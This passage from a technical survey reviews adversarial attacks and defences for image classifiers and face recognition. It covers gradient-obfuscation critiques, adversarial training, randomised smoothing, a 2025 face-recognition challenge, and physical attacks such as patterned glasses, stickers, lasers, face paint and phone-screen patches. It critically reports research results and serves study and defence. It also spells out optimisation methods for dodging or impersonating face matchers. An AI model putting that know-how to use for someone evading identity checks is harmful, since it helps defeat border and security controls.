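Attacks that rely on transfer tend to fit the substitute model too closely, so researchers use methods that make the perturbation depend less on that one network. One resizes and pads the image at random before each step, another averages the gradients from several scaled copies of the image, and a third carries momentum over from earlier steps.

Query attacks need no substitute model. If the system returns a score, the attacker can query it with one pixel value slightly raised, then slightly lowered, to measure how the score changes with that value. A single gradient over the 37,632 values of a 112 by 112 face crop would take 75,264 queries, so practical attacks change many values at once and keep the changes that help. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an evolutionary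 search of this kind to make images on which two classifiers disagree. Each round tried 22 candidates and moved towards the best of them, for at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 candidates. The search covered the 130 numbers that controlled an image generator, far fewer than the number of pixel values.

If the system answers only yes or no, the attacker can begin with a photograph that it already accepts, such as one of the victim, and change it in small steps towards the attacker's own face, keeping only the steps that still get a yes. Dong and colleagues demonstrated an attack on face recognition that used yes-or-no answers in 2019. An operator can make all these searches harder by hiding the score and limiting the number of tries.

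### Defences that only hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who can see the model, though one was not meant as a standalone defence. Seven of them worked by denying attackers a useful gradient, but inputs that fooled the models still existed. Athalye and colleagues bypassed six of the seven completely and one partly.

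Some of the seven defences transformed the image with an operation that has no useful gradient. If a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels, for example, a small change such as 0.41 to 0.42 usually disappears, so the computed gradient is zero. But the rounded image is still close to the original. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the real defence forwards to get the model's answer, and ignored the rounding when they computed the gradient backwards. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

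Other defences added randomness, for example by resizing each image to a random size and padding it. The gradient for one random draw is of little use against the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws. The inventors of the resizing defence had dismissed a broader attack of this sort as "computationally impossible". The remaining defences ran a long repeated calculation whose gradient vanished or exploded, and the attackers replaced that calculation with a simpler equivalent.

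| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its developers reported | Under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of colour values | 50% | 0% |
| Coarse coding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The second row is the most awkward for the developers, because adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy on the same test. Adding the coding made this defence worse, because the developers had trained the network against an attack that the coding weakened.

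Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is only hiding its gradient. A single large step may do better than many small ones, or an attack without access to the model may do better than one with full access. Allowing larger changes to the image may not make attacks more successful, or random noise may find errors that a gradient search missed. The developers' own results for the coarse coding showed the second sign. Adversarial images made on another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack with full access left it at 80%.

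They also argue for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Defences could be published without such a test. On the 2020 leaderboard, four published defences with clean accuracy of 89% or more had robust accuracy between 0.00% and 1.35%. RobustBench now generally accepts only models that have a usable gradient, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust.

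### Adversarial training

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken both used adversarial training. The developer takes a batch of training photographs, runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each to find a harmful change within the allowed limit, and adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered versions correctly. The attack must be run again for each batch because every adjustment changes the model's weak points. With three attack steps per image, each update takes four gradient computations instead of one.

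The model that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Athalye and colleagues' attack in 2018. AutoAttack lowered that only to 44.04% by 2020, so the original claim has held up far better than those in the table above. Later developers raised the figure with larger networks and much more data, including millions of generated images.

The method reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The loss also varies between image categories and groups of people.

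Adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that training against L∞ changes gives only limited protection under other measures. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the full set of such corruptions, but the fog result is still poor for outdoor cameras, which encounter bad weather more often than attacks.

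### How far the defences have come

The table gives robust accuracy for the standard L∞ budgets, which are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Test and model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model (history, published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best in late 2020 (history) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
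| CIFAR-10, best now | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, people (estimate) | Not estimated | About 90% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, best now | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The "best now" entries come from models of 2023 and 2024. Progress on the leaderboard has slowed, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest model was two years old. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still gives 74% as the best result on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from a training method that uses the internal features of image generators.

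Even these scores may be slightly too high. Bunzel, who used only AutoAttack's results, reports 75.28% for another CIFAR-10 model and 62.12% for its ImageNet counterpart. RobustBench uses the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and lists the same models at 73.10% and 58.92%.

The human estimate comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which also produced the best CIFAR-10 model. That model got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images wrong, and the researchers showed those images to three people and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. On average, the people labelled about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have got all the other images right, their average accuracy is 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy is 85.31%.

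The people also did worse on the attacked images than on the originals, by 25% on average. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a change of 8/255 computed against a robust model can alter what the image seems to show. Such an image hardly counts as an adversarial example, since the definition excludes changes that alter the content. A perfect score at this budget is therefore probably impossible, and the researchers' own projection also levels off at about 90%. The current record took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million generated images. By the same projection, closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

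Robust models also classify some images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images on which pairs from a set of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted each image. Each classifier agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because each answer matched exactly one classifier of the pair. The more informative results are that none of the four did noticeably better than the others, and that 17 other robust models, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

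### Guarantees: randomised smoothing

Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is only an upper limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, since a better attack may lower it. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put forward in 2019, can be applied to any classifier and gives a lower limit that holds against any attack.

1. Make many copies of the image, say 100,000, and add fresh random noise to every value of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).
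2. Classify every copy and answer with the most common label.
3. From the count, work out a cautious lower bound p for the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for every change whose L2 size is below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the average. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value of z for which that share is p.

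The guarantee holds because changing the image by δ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new distributions overlap heavily if δ is small compared with the noise. In the worst case, the label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat". The true share is then at least 98.9%, with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so R = 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. No change smaller than 0.57 can alter the answer, and a change of size 0.25 would leave "cat" with at least 90% of the copies.

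A radius of 0.57 is small, about a third of the change made by turning one pixel from black to white. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, each value changes by about 0.4/255, a tenth of the usual ImageNet budget. Even if all 100,000 copies had agreed, R would have been only 0.95. More noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes the cat harder for the classifier to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5.

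A separate line of work builds the guarantee into the network by limiting how fast its scores can change. If no score can change by more than the L2 distance that the image moves, a lead of 0.6 between the top two labels cannot disappear until the image has moved at least 0.3. Such networks need only one run per image, but they too lose clean accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes such networks with up to billions of parameters and compares them with a 2022 CIFAR-10 network that had 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42. The new networks did better on clean images and at smaller radii, but the old one still had higher certified accuracy at 0.42. Extra generated training images have since added up to 8 points to certified accuracy, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*.

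### The 2025 face recognition challenge

Results from classifiers with ten or a thousand categories don't carry over directly to a face matcher, which has no fixed set of labels. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) report a competition on digital face images. They made the attacked training images with ten methods, using the public matcher ArcFace as the substitute model. None of the attacks had access to the systems under test, so their success depended on transfer.

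For the final test, the organisers used good-quality private photographs, similar to those in visa applications, and mostly new attack methods. They made 44,000 dodging images with four methods and 220,000 impersonation images with two. Two of the dodging methods needed no model. One draws a grid of black lines over the face, and the other corrupts the most significant bits of the pixel values. Both changes are plainly visible, so they test a matcher's accuracy on damaged pictures more than its resistance to small computed changes.

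In the first task, detection, entrants had to tell attacked images from clean ones. BioLab, a team from two Italian universities, won with an entry that missed 0.19% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean photographs. Team-Roma's entry wrongly flagged only about 0.43% of the clean photographs but missed 8.73% of the attacks, largely because it was poor at detecting the black grid. Kilany and Mahfouz describe using such detectors to clean only the flagged images, so that cleaning doesn't degrade genuine photographs.

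In the second task, resilience, entrants built matchers to withstand attack. The score was (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate), where the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. Team-Roma won with an equal error rate of 25.93% and an attack success rate of 30.84%, for a score of 0.5123. The next team, Gradient Ascent, scored 0.4239. Their attack success rates depended heavily on the attack method.

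| Attack | Aim | Success against Team-Roma | Success against Gradient Ascent's best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pixel bits | Dodging | 81.75% | 99.95% |
| Black grid | Dodging | 71.09% | 73.15% |
| Gradient attack in patches | Dodging | 40.63% | 27.57% |
| Gradient attack over several scales | Dodging | 14.00% | 20.81% |
| Gradient attack in patches | Impersonation | 19.84% | 13.87% |
| Gradient attack over several scales | Impersonation | 6.10% | 10.86% |

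Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is easier than impersonation across all teams. The gradient attacks on the two entries in the table support this, since dodging succeeded about twice as often as impersonation. The weakest entry shows the reverse, but its equal error rate on clean photographs was 39.24%, so it could barely tell people apart.

None of the entries resembled a commercial matcher. Team-Roma's equal error rate on clean photographs was 4.11%, so at that threshold about one stranger in 24 matched without any attack, which makes the 6.10% in the last row much less alarming. The main weakness of the test is that the organisers made the attacks first. Team-Roma then won by blurring each photograph slightly before comparing it. Blurring is differentiable, so an attacker who knew of it could include it in the gradient computation. The resilience scores therefore measure performance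 only against attackers who know nothing of the defence. This is the easiest condition for a defender, and many of the 2018 defences had looked strong under it.

### When the attacker does not know the preprocessing

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested what happens when the attacker makes the wrong assumption about preprocessing, meaning how the target system detects the face or resizes the crop. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities. The attacker and the target used the same ArcFace matcher, so only the preprocessing differed. The table gives the success rates of one of the attacks, LowKey, which its inventors designed to protect people's online photographs from unwanted face recognition.

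| Face detector the attacker assumed | System uses the same detector | System uses RetinaFace | System uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| YOLO | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Dlib | 100% | 48% | 23% |
| Centerface | 100% | 53% | 22% |

Each detector draws its box around the face a little differently, and a pattern computed for one crop fits another badly. MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace produce similar crops, so attacks carry over between them. The resizing method hardly mattered. Even when the attack was computed with the right detector, the altered pixels shifted the detected box slightly, which weakened the attack.

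An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing can recover much of the loss by averaging over the likely options, as Athalye and colleagues did with random defences. When Croft and colleagues computed each step over a mixture of detectors and resizing methods, LowKey's success rate against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. Secret preprocessing therefore hinders an attacker only if they fail to guess the range of likely options, and the common face detectors are public software.

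The study's match threshold was loose enough for 5% of strangers to pass, which makes dodging harder than at a strict border gate. But a real attacker would rarely know the recognition model, and the attack would have been even less effective against a different one.

### What an experiment on files can establish

A successful attack on an image file proves that some alteration within the perturbation budget makes the model give a wrong answer, and low robust accuracy shows that this is true for many of the test images. These results measure worst-case sensitivity, which a developer needs to compare two models. They do not give the probability that a deployed system will fail, because the experimenter supplies the attacker, the altered file and direct access to the model.

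A real attacker needs a way to submit an altered image file to the system. A visa application is one of the more plausible routes, since the applicant chooses the portrait. But the applicant may get only one attempt, without seeing a score, and a clerk may look at the picture. An applicant who wants to match someone else could also submit a blend of two faces or a lookalike's photograph, neither of which requires knowledge of gradients. At a staffed gate with a live camera, the attacker has no file to submit. Experiments on files also don't measure how many people would go to this trouble when an easier fraud is available.

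## Physical trials on face recognition in the laboratory

A person in front of a camera can change what it records but cannot set pixel values directly. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face recognition network with changes that averaged 1.7 on the 0 to 255 scale when they could edit every pixel of a face. Printing a computed pattern and scanning it introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as large, so a pattern that faint would be lost among the printing errors.

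Printing is only one source of error. Fine detail blurs as the person moves away from the camera, and the camera's software adjusts colour and contrast. The light varies, the head turns, and a pattern on a hat or on skin bends. The system then crops and resizes the face, and a wrong guess about the crop was enough to weaken Croft and colleagues' attacks on files. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 papers published since 2016. They add that a physical attacker can change the face but not the background, while attacks on files usually alter the whole picture.

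### Optimising over many conditions

Researchers therefore give up the faint change to the whole picture and make a strong change to a small part of it. If x is the photograph and p is the pattern on an accessory, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·p,

where M is 1 for the pixels that the accessory covers and 0 for the rest. The pattern may use any colour, so the attacker's budget is the area covered, not the size of the change to each value. The eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues used covered about 6.5% of the image, or some 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels.

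The pattern must also work in conditions that the attacker cannot predict. The standard method, expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern with the best average result over many simulated conditions. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, a study of stickers worn on hats, give the formula for a classifier. For dodging a face matcher, it becomes

min over p of E[ s( g(x, p), a ) ], with g drawn from T.

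T is a set of simulated conditions, such as head angles, distances and kinds of light, and g is one of these conditions, drawn at random. The term g(x, p) is the picture a camera would take, in that condition, of the person wearing the pattern. As before, s is the similarity score, here between that picture and the enrolled photograph a, and E is the average score over the conditions. For impersonation, a is the victim's photograph and the attacker maximises the average.

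There are too many conditions to try them all, so the attacker estimates the average:

1. Draw a batch of random conditions and simulate how the pattern would look in each.
2. Run the matcher on every simulated picture and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pattern's colours.
3. Average these gradients and change the pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Repeat with new conditions until the score stops falling.

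Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging against defences that resize images at random.

Suppose a person normally scores 0.8 against their enrolled photograph and the match threshold is 0.6. One pattern lowers the score by 0.6 in one head position and does nothing in nine others, for an average reduction of 0.06. Another lowers it by 0.3 in all ten positions, which is enough to avoid a match every time. The method selects the second pattern because its average reduction is larger, even though the first has twice the effect on a single image in its best position. A pattern with a good average can still fail in a few positions, and the method does not account for conditions that the researchers did not simulate.

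Most designs penalise abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, because cameras do not capture such changes accurately. Some also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce, though Komkov and Petiushko found this made no difference in their experiments.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, used simulation to measure how many more queries it takes to make an attack robust to varied conditions. They adjusted the colour of the light on a picture of a face until a spoof check, which should reject photographs and screens, accepted it as a live person. Simulating varied conditions during the search raised the average number of queries from 76 to 24,315, and the share of later variations in which the result fooled the check from 53% to 87%.

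### Eyeglass frames and a hat

Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on paper and fixed them to ordinary glasses. With full access to the weights, they attacked two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both groups included the three researchers who wore the glasses. Each researcher tried to avoid being recognised by each network and to impersonate one randomly chosen person on it. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Without the patterned glasses, the networks recognised them in every photograph.

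The table gives the share of photographs in which each attempt succeeded. In the last column, a photograph counts as a success only if the network assigned the victim a probability of at least 85% (10-person network) or 90% (143-person network). These thresholds kept ordinary false matches at or near zero and still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation, with threshold |
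|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network until the researchers enlarged the frames to 10% of the image. They suspect the network had learned to associate glasses with C, the only enrolled person who wore them in the training photographs.

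Both networks were classifiers with a fixed list of names. Without a threshold, such a network assigns every face one of those names, so a dodger succeeds whenever any other name scores higher than their own. The trial shows that a printed pattern can still work when photographed, but it is therefore weaker evidence about matchers that compare embeddings. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), by the same team, reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

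Komkov and Petiushko attacked an embedding matcher, the public ArcFace model, again with full access. Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a hat with a dodging sticker computed for their own face. They compared each person's score with the sticker to the score in the same hat without it, so the hat cannot explain the difference. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5. The two exceptions were children under ten, whose scores were lower to begin with.

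They gave no success rate, because success depends on the match threshold, but they cited thresholds for ArcFace from 0.328 to 0.823, for false acceptance rates between 10% and 0.1%. Nine of the ten stickers pushed the score below 0.2, which would count as dodging at any of these thresholds. Four of the participants then posed with their heads tilted or turned and in different light. The scores rose somewhat, most when the head leaned back and less of the sticker was visible, but the attack still worked. The stickers also lowered the scores from other public models, though by less.

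### The infrared laser

The eyeglass frames and stickers are fixed once printed. Wang and colleagues wanted an attack that the wearer could adjust on the spot and that people nearby would not see, so they used a laser that makes a bright blur in the picture. As the laser's power rises, the blur first makes the matcher confuse the wearer with someone else, then stops it recognising anyone, and finally hides the face from the detector.

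Fifteen people took part in trials against open models. Untuned settings worked poorly. Five randomly chosen wearers tried 190 power levels against the FaceNet model, and on average only 18 levels (9.4%) let them avoid recognition. A level that worked for one wearer could make another match a stranger or go undetected. When all 15 tried to impersonate five randomly chosen people, at most 0.77% of attempts succeeded for any victim, and two of the five were never matched at any power level. Matching anyone at all was much easier, and all 15 could pass as at least one person in a gallery of 1,000.

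Wang and colleagues therefore simulated the laser's effect on photographs of the wearers and tried only the combinations of wearer, victim and power that worked best in the simulation. They report, for example, a success rate of 80% within 8 seconds. The simulation requires the recognition network, the camera's properties and the list of enrolled people. Because only the most promising pairs were tried, the 80% does not apply to a particular attacker trying to be recognised as a particular person.

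An earlier infrared device, the cap in *Invisible Mask* (2018), reached a dodging rate of 100%. Wang and colleagues object that the cap only stopped the system from detecting a face, and they point out that its impersonation trial involved one attacker and four successful targets.

### A patch and face paint that work on anyone

A pattern computed for one face generally does not help other wearers. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) looked for a single forehead patch that would help any wearer avoid recognition, using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned. Their greedy search tries a batch of random additions to the patch, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats from there. It also restarts from a blank patch at intervals in case it gets stuck. The whole search took about 10,000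 queries.

Ten people then walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, in 60-second videos. The researchers added reference photographs of these people to two public face collections and counted the frames in which the system misidentified the wearer.

| Collection searched | ArcFace, indoors | ArcFace, outdoors | FaceNet, indoors | FaceNet, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (about 13,000 images) | 63.4% | 65.5% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
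| CelebA (about 203,000 images) | 66.6% | 71.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The patch worked better on FaceNet than on ArcFace, although the search had queried ArcFace but not FaceNet. A control on image files suggests that this is because covering the forehead easily confuses FaceNet, rather than because the patch transfers unusually well. In that control, an unoptimised piece of another person's forehead fooled FaceNet on 68.2% of the test pairs from the first collection and ArcFace on only 5.7%. The computed patch reached 86.4% and 80.7% in the same test, so the optimisation mattered far more against ArcFace. The video results have no such control, so it is unclear how much a blank patch would have done.

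Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, ran a larger trial of face paint meant to protect people's privacy in places such as protests. They used four models to compute simple designs that anyone could copy, and chose those that also worked on other models. After painting 20 people, they took 1,120 photographs from several angles and at two distances. They tested whether ten open models could recognise pairs of photographs as showing the same person.

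| Paint | Average accuracy on generated images | Average accuracy on the 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% or more for every model | 99.5% |
| Random design | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best computed design | 26.2% | 80.2% |

For the middle column, the researchers had an image generator paint the designs onto photographs of public figures. This simulation ranked the designs correctly but greatly exaggerated their effect. One large model, IResNet100, recognised 11.7% of the generated pairs and 95.0% of the real ones. Part of the gap may come from the photographs, because the real ones were sharp, evenly lit and taken on one day, which makes recognition easier, while the generator worked on pictures taken in varied conditions.

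The random design, which serves as a control, shows that ordinary paint accounts for about 5 of the 19 points lost. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. The most effective design cut one version of FaceNet to 48.7%, but the transformer models, a newer type of network, stayed above 90%.

Several participants said that they could not unlock their phones while wearing the paint, but nobody measured how often the phones failed. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a stricter threshold than their experiment did, and that searches of very large galleries might also be easier to dodge. They concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

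### Ghost Attack

In *Ghost Attack* (October 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka tried an impersonation that needs no computed pattern and no knowledge of the matcher. They adapted Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which an angled pane of glass reflects a hidden image so that it seems to float on the stage. In their version, the glass stands between the attacker and the camera and reflects the victim's face over the attacker's. They aimed to defeat the matcher, the spoof check and a detector for morphs, which are portraits blended from two people's faces.

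The researchers displayed photographs of 100 people on a laptop screen, reflected a second person's face over each, and filmed the result. They used no live participants and argue that including them would not have changed their conclusions. That claim should be tested, because a real head has depth and moves, and the room lights it differently from a screen.

The five open matchers accepted the reflected face as the victim in 0% to 7.3% of frames when their thresholds let 1% of strangers match. That rate is 10,000 times higher than the one-in-a-million default in NIST's one-to-one test. Fitzsimmons and Czajka note that a strict system might require a stronger reflection, and so different equipment. Their highest reported figure, 32.75% of frames for ArcFace, comes from a threshold that lets 5% of strangers match. In most of those frames, ArcFace matched the image to a third person who appeared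 in neither picture, and a threshold that loose produces many such matches even without the illusion.

The results for the spoof checks are hard to interpret. Every frame was a recording of a laptop screen, which a spoof check should reject, yet the three detectors accepted 89.75% to 95% of frames with no reflection. With the reflection at full strength, they accepted 79.5% to 94.5%, and two of the three accepted fewer frames than without it. The high acceptance rates therefore come mostly from the detectors and the setup rather than the illusion.

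Four morph detectors that the researchers had trained themselves missed between 16% and 61% of the frames when set to wrongly flag 3% of genuine images. The same detectors varied widely on ordinary digital morphs, with two catching all of them, one missing 40% and one missing all of them. The reflections failed as morphs, because a successful morph must match both people and at most 0.4% of the frames did.

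### Whether an attack has to be inconspicuous

Sharif and colleagues designed their glasses to look natural because bystanders or guards may notice a strange disguise, and because a wearer with ordinary-looking glasses can blame a failed match on chance. Cao and colleagues questioned whether a natural look matters at an unattended gate, and argued that researchers should judge an attack by how cheap it is and how easily an untrained person could carry it out.

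Attackers who don't need to hide the pattern from people can use larger patterns, which work better. Wang and colleagues cite a sticker study in which raising the covered area from 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixels raised the success rate from 10% to about 90%. A change that is obvious to people may also not stand out to software. Cao and colleagues tested two existing detectors of adversarial images on their coloured light, and the better one scored 0.71 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

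The researchers' own attack used a printed portrait of the victim under coloured light to fool the spoof check, not the matcher. On an open system, the check accepted 7% of plain prints and 96% of prints under the tuned light, and 88% of the attacks passed the whole process, including the match. The researchers also asked 40 industry workers, recruited on a paid crowd-work site, to compare types of attack, and 78% thought that visible attacks, such as patches and coloured light, did more harm than nearly invisible ones. These opinions support the argument only weakly, because the researchers chose the examples and included their own attack.

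The argument holds for unstaffed gates and identity checks at home, but not for staffed border posts or police searches in which an officer looks at the picture.

### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Systems attacked | Attacker's access | People | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | Two purpose-built classifiers | White-box | 3 | Both | Dodging in 80–100% of photographs, impersonation in 16–100% |
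| Komkov and Petiushko | ArcFace | White-box | 10 | Dodging | Score below 0.2 for nine people |
| Wang and colleagues | Open models | White-box for the tuned attack | 15 | Both | Untuned: dodging at 9.4% of power levels, chosen victim matched in at most 0.77% of attempts |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | ArcFace and FaceNet | Scores from ArcFace, none for FaceNet | 10 | Dodging | 63–72% of frames on ArcFace, 92–99% on FaceNet |
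| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Ten open models | White-box for four, none for six | 20 | Dodging | Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Five open models | None | 0 | Impersonation | Victim matched in 0–7.3% of frames |

Dodging was easier than impersonation whenever one team tried both, as it was in the 2025 competition on image files. A dodger can move the embedding in any direction away from the enrolled photograph, but an impersonator has to move it close to one particular person's embedding, which may be far away. Differences in that distance help explain why the same glasses method succeeded every time for one pair of people but only one time in six for another.

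Counting success by frame makes dodging look easier than it would be at a gate. According to Wang and colleagues, most systems keep taking pictures until they identify the person, so an impersonator needs only one good frame, while a dodger must stay unrecognised in all of them. If a patch works in 65% of frames and a gate checks ten independent frames, the wearer would escape recognition in all ten only 1.3% of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the true chance is higher, but still below 65%. More frames help an impersonator. In the Ghost Attack trial, the matcher on which the attack worked best accepted the victim's face in 7.3% of frames, but in at least one frame of 27% of the videos.

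Access to the target model mattered less than which model the attacker targeted. Patterns made without access to FaceNet fooled it more often than they fooled the models used to design them, and newer models resisted even patterns computed with their own weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues observe that research on physical attacks tends to lag behind and concentrate on older models, so high success rates may partly reflect systems that operators have replaced. The need for queries is a weaker obstacle than it seems. At ten requests per second, which Kaznacheev and colleagues cite as the default limit on one paid commercial service, 10,000 queries would take about 17 minutes. An attacker could also run the search on a public model, as Kaznacheev and colleagues did, and hope that the result transfers.

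These studies provide little evidence on commercial products. Sharif and colleagues used computed glasses to impersonate all four chosen victims on Face++, a commercial service, with an average of 25 to 134 queries. However, they altered image files instead of printing the glasses, and they had enrolled only ten people. Cao and colleagues photographed prints under coloured light and submitted 500 of the pictures to two commercial spoof checks, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. These rates are far below the 96% on the open model, but the researchers had picked the colours at random because they could not query the products enough to tune the colours. The products also had defences outside the model. One required a margin around the face, which exposed the edge of the paper, and another rejected many pictures because of the coloured light.

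The number of participants limits how far every result generalizes. If an attack works for all three people who try it, the share of the population for whom it would work could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. Ten successes out of ten would raise that lower bound to 74%, and 20 out of 20 to 86%. More photographs of the same people would not raise it, since they add no new faces. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but the three people in the eyeglass trial were the researchers themselves.

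Few teams have tested attacks outside the laboratory. In their review, Wang, Zhou and colleagues list 26 papers that tested attacks under controlled conditions and only four that tested them on complete systems, such as phone unlocking, under uncontrolled conditions.

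## Tests on commercial face recognition and road-sign systems

Attackers of commercial products lack most of the information that laboratory attacks rely on. The buyer of a face recognition camera rarely learns which network it runs, how it crops the face or what its match threshold is. Croft and colleagues showed that a wrong guess about the cropping alone can badly weaken an attack. Researchers have still tried black-box attacks on cameras, cloud services and cars, using transfer or score queries.

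### A patch on a phone screen

In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues tested a dodging attack called DiPA on a commercial face recognition camera. The attacker displays an adversarial pattern on a smartphone held near the mouth, which avoids the colour errors of printing.

The researchers could not compute gradients on the camera or query it thousands of times, so they optimised the patch on three open models, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace. For each wearer they looked for the patch p that minimises

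cos( F₁(A(x, p)), F₁(x) ) + cos( F₂(A(x, p)), F₂(x) ) + cos( F₃(A(x, p)), F₃(x) ).

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the three embedding networks, x is a photograph of the wearer, and A(x, p) is that photograph with the patch added. Each cosine measures the similarity between a network's embeddings of the two pictures. A patch that lowers all three cosines has a better chance of working on a fourth network than one fitted to a single model. The networks take face images of only 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse for a phone display, so the researchers optimised a larger patch and shrank it before each comparison. DiPA had two versions, one that penalised abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, as methods for printed patches do, and one that did not.

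The table compares the two versions with three earlier methods, all shown on the phone. The last column gives the average similarity between patched and clean photographs on Face++, a commercial cloud service. Lower similarity is better for the attacker.

| Method | Camera failed to identify the wearer | Average confidence that a face was present | Similarity on Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPA, with smoothness penalty | 56% | 61.6 | 0.755 |
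| DiPA, without penalty | 48% | 62.6 | 0.777 |
| AdvMask | 28% | 56.3 | 0.784 |
| FaceOff | 24% | 52.0 | 0.787 |
| Sibling-Attack | 24% | 43.9 | 0.804 |

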